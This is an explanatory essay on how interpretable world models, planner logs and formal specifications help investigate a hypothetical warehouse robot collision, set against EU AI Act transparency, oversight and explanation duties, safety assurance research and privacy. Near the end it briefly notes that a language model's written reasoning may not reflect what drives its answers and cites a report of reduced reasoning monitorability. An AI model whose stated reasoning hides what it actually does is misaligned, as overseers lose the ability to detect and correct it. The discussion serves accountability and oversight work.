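| Correcting the system | Yes: engineers can replace one component | Partly: a probe helps to locate the fault | Yes: engineers can work on one concept | Yes: engineers can change one rule |
| Assigning responsibility | Partly: it narrows the fault to a component | No | Partly: it separates wrong inputs from wrong choices | Partly: it shows which assumptions someone approved |

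Decoding information from a system's internal state with a probe helps experts but is of little use to anyone else, because the probe doesn't show whether the system used that information. A formal specification can be just as unhelpful to the person affected, since a rule such as "if x17 > 0.4, refuse" is exact but doesn't explain the decision.

Named variables matter most when someone wants to contest a decision. Suppose a warehouse company's software predicts how many orders each worker would pack on a night shift, and the company offers the shifts to those with the highest predictions. A worker who gets none sees the entry "unplanned absences: 14" and can show that 12 of those days were approved leave. If the software had represented her as 192 unlabelled numbers, she could only have complained about the result.

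### A robot strikes a worker

A robot is carrying a shelf down a warehouse aisle at 1.5 metres a second. A worker is crouching 2.1 metres ahead to pick up a box. The robot chooses an action once a second and needs 0.8 metres to stop, so braking now would leave 1.3 metres between them. Instead it drives on. A second later it brakes, but it is 0.6 metres away and can't stop before reaching the worker. The robot's design determines what investigators can learn from the log.

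If the robot runs on a direct policy, the log contains camera images and motor commands. Investigators can rerun the policy on the same image and on edited versions of it. If the policy outputs a brake command when they replace the crouching worker with a standing one, her posture is probably why the robot didn't brake. But the policy did not predict what would happen if the robot drove on, so investigators have no prediction to compare with what happened.

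A JEPA planner can leave a record of its predictions. Suppose its cost is the delay in seconds, plus 100 if a learned readout puts the predicted distance to a person below 1 metre. Suppose also that its log shows it evaluated stopping, at a cost of 5 for a 5-second delay, but chose to drive on at a cost of 0 because the predicted distance was 1.2 metres. The penalty was large enough to make the planner stop if it had correctly predicted a distance of 0.6 metres, since driving on would then have had a cost of 100.

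The fault must then be in the encoder, the readout or the predictor. Investigators encode the images from both moments, and the readout gives 2.1 and 0.6 metres, which match a ceiling camera's measurements. The encoder and readout are therefore correct about the distance, so the fault is in the predictor. The investigators find that people nearly always stepped aside for the robot in the predictor's training recordings.

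Logging every prediction a planner makes takes a lot of storage. A planner that simulates 1,000 sequences of 10 steps makes 10,000 predictions per decision. With 192 numbers per prediction and 4 bytes per number, each decision takes 7.7 megabytes. At one decision per second, that is about 220 gigabytes for each robot over an eight-hour shift. Engineers can instead store the input images, the exact version of the networks and the random seeds, and recompute the predictions after an accident.

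Bariach warns that in systems with several layers it is hard to tell whether a failure came from the agent's policy, the world model or the interaction between them. Separate components make this easier, but the interaction remains a problem. A predictor that is right 99.9% of the time and a planner that always finds the best-scoring plan may each meet their requirements. Together they can still cause accidents, because the planner's search favours plans that rely on the predictor's rare mistakes. A court would then have to assign responsibility even though both suppliers' parts had passed their tests.

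A model with named concepts might have logged "person: yes, distance: 2.1 m, posture: walking". A safety officer with no knowledge of neural networks can see that the posture is wrong. When the officer changes it to "crouching" and reruns the decision, the robot stops, which confirms that the wrong posture caused the collision. This works only if posture is on the model's list of concepts. Otherwise every value in the log could be correct, and the officer would learn only that the list was incomplete.

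In a formally specified model, the mistake could be a single line:

next_distance = distance − robot_speed + 0.6

The line assumes that people walk away from the robot at 0.6 metres a second, so the predicted distance is 2.1 − 1.5 + 0.6 = 1.2 metres. A proof that uses this line can be correct and still not apply to someone who stands still. If engineers replace 0.6 with 0, the predicted distance falls to 0.6 metres and the planner has to reject driving on, in any aisle. The version history also shows who added the line and who approved it. But if the camera had missed the worker, the rules would not have been at fault, and investigators would again have to examine a neural network.

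These logs are not enough to determine who is responsible. If the manufacturer's instructions ban people from the aisles while robots are moving, and the warehouse company ignored them, the company may be liable even though the prediction was wrong.

### What EU law asks for

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could affect its accuracy. Where relevant, they must also explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

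Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limitations, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely, for example with a button. In the warehouse, a supervisor would have had less than 0.9 seconds to notice the danger and press the button. Someone supervising 20 such robots would face 1,200 decisions a minute. Readable variables are therefore more useful for setting limits beforehand and investigating afterwards than for checking each decision as it happens.

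*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation should also give people a basis for exercising their rights, according to *Recital 171* in the act's preamble, as reproduced by DATUREX GmbH.

The right applies only to decisions based on systems in Annex III of the act, which lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and the management of workers. Annex III also lists critical infrastructure, but the right does not cover it. The injured worker probably could not use Article 86 to ask why the robot drove on. She could probably use it if the company later cut her shifts because software predicted that she would work more slowly after the injury.

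None of the three articles mentions world models or requires a particular kind of representation. Article 13 requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency" and asks for information about the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools available, so a provider could try to comply by adding an explanation tool to an unreadable model. *Recital 72*, in the preamble published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, goes a little further and aims for deployers to understand how the system works, which is easier with named variables. But a preamble only guides how courts read the articles and creates no duties of its own.

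Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Article 86 was not postponed, but it depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which were postponed, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

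Besides changing the date, the omnibus took machinery, including the warehouse robot, out of most of the AI Act. It told the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that this concerns AI such as anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but EUROGIP notes that the protection will depend on what the new AI requirements contain. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* criticises the change because workers can be badly hurt or killed when such AI fails.

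The manufacturer's stated purpose for the AI also matters. Under the preamble to the omnibus, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it only automates a task or improves performance. A manufacturer could argue that its planner only finds efficient routes, while a separate laser scanner prevents collisions. The strictest rules might then cover the scanner but not the world model, even if the model's prediction led to an accident.

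### Prediction and assurance

In safety engineering, "assurance" means building justified confidence that a system will be acceptably safe in its intended setting. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), from the University of York, argues that good predictions are not enough for assurance. Engineers also need to know how uncertain the predictions are, which assumptions they depend on, what causes what, and which limits the system must stay within. Much of this information remains outside current world models.

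Suppose that robots drive slowly in dim aisles and have 2 near misses per 1,000 trips there, but drive fast in bright aisles and have 6. A model that has learned only this pattern would predict that dimming the lights makes an aisle safer. Dimming a bright aisle would probably make it more dangerous if the robots kept driving fast. An auditor who has to approve new lighting needs a model that represents speed and visibility as separate causes.

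Zou also points out that the planner, the simulator, the monitoring software and the written safety case may each make different assumptions about uncertainty or acceptable risk. For instance, the simulator might assume that people keep walking, while the safety case assumes that only trained staff enter the aisles. Each could pass an audit on its own even though their assumptions are inconsistent.

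*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a formally specified model of the conditions under which a system can operate safely. The model combines logical constraints, probabilities and causal links. Engineers would use it to analyse hazards, derive safety requirements and monitor the running system. In the warehouse, such a model could include the condition that the robot's predictions hold only while everyone in the aisle is walking, and a monitor could stop the robot whenever someone isn't walking.

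The monitor would still need a camera and a network that can recognise a crouching person. The paper's illustrative examples from autonomous driving are some evidence that engineers can write such models, but not that the models prevent accidents. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) are similarly cautious, expecting that combining several extensions of conventional methods may go some way towards the confidence that engineers have in conventional safety-critical systems.

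### Problems that explicit models can create

Anyone who can read a model of a workplace can also read what it records about the people there. The posture log that helps accident investigators would also let an employer count how often each worker sits down.

*Are there humans in world models?* (Chatellier, 2026), written for the innovation laboratory of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, examines such risks. Developers of world models want video, touch and movement data, and see smart glasses as one possible source. These data are always linked to a person and may be sensitive. People also struggle to exercise their right to have their data erased from huge collections of online video. European data protection law requires developers to consider before training which personal data they need. For example, a model that prevents collisions needs data on where people are and how they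 move, but not on who they are.

Leaving the variables unlabelled does not protect privacy, because someone with enough labelled examples may be able to train a probe that recovers the same information. Labels can also make it easier to erase personal data. A company can search a readable log for the entries about one worker and delete them, but removing her from the weights of a network trained on recordings of her would be much harder.

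Someone also has to decide which concepts the model contains and what counts as recognising them well enough. Bariach considers both questions ethical as well as technical. Suppose 1,000 people cross the robots' paths in a month, ten of them in wheelchairs. A detector that misses all ten but recognises everyone else is 99% accurate. It would meet a company target of 99%, even though the people it endangers had no say in setting that target.

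Chatellier reports that in March 2026 LeCun told the newspaper *Libération* that society and its democratic institutions, not people like him, should decide on the best use of AI. But engineers make many of these decisions long before any institution sees the system. Even with learned representations, their choice of recordings and training method largely determines what the model can distinguish. A written list of concepts has the advantage that a trade union or a disability organisation can read it and point out what is missing.

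A readable explanation can also give the wrong cause, as with the "pedestrian" label that had no effect on the braking, or a concept score that leaks other information. Similarly, the reasoning that a language model writes out may not reflect what determines its answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a decrease in the monitorability of that model's written reasoning, meaning how well a monitor can use it to detect what the model is doing.

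A planner's cost log has an advantage as an explanation, because the planner does choose the plan with the lowest cost. That advantage is lost if a language model then turns the log into a plausible story for an injured worker. Auditors can test such explanations by removing the stated cause. For example, they could take 200 stops that a robot's software attributed to a person in the aisle, delete the person from the model's state and rerun each decision. If the robot still stops in 40 cases, something else was enough to cause those stops, and the explanation for them was at best incomplete.

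Accurate information does not guarantee better judgements. Article 14 requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, and a tidy list of concepts could strengthen that tendency. Supervisors also need to know a concept's right value to correct it, and they may not know it when they have to approve an action beforehand.

A useful experiment would compare supervisors who see only the planned action with others who also see the concepts or a simulated outcome. It should count both the wrong and the right decisions that each group stops. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because if 10 of 100 decisions are wrong, a supervisor who approves everything is right 90 times without stopping any of the errors.
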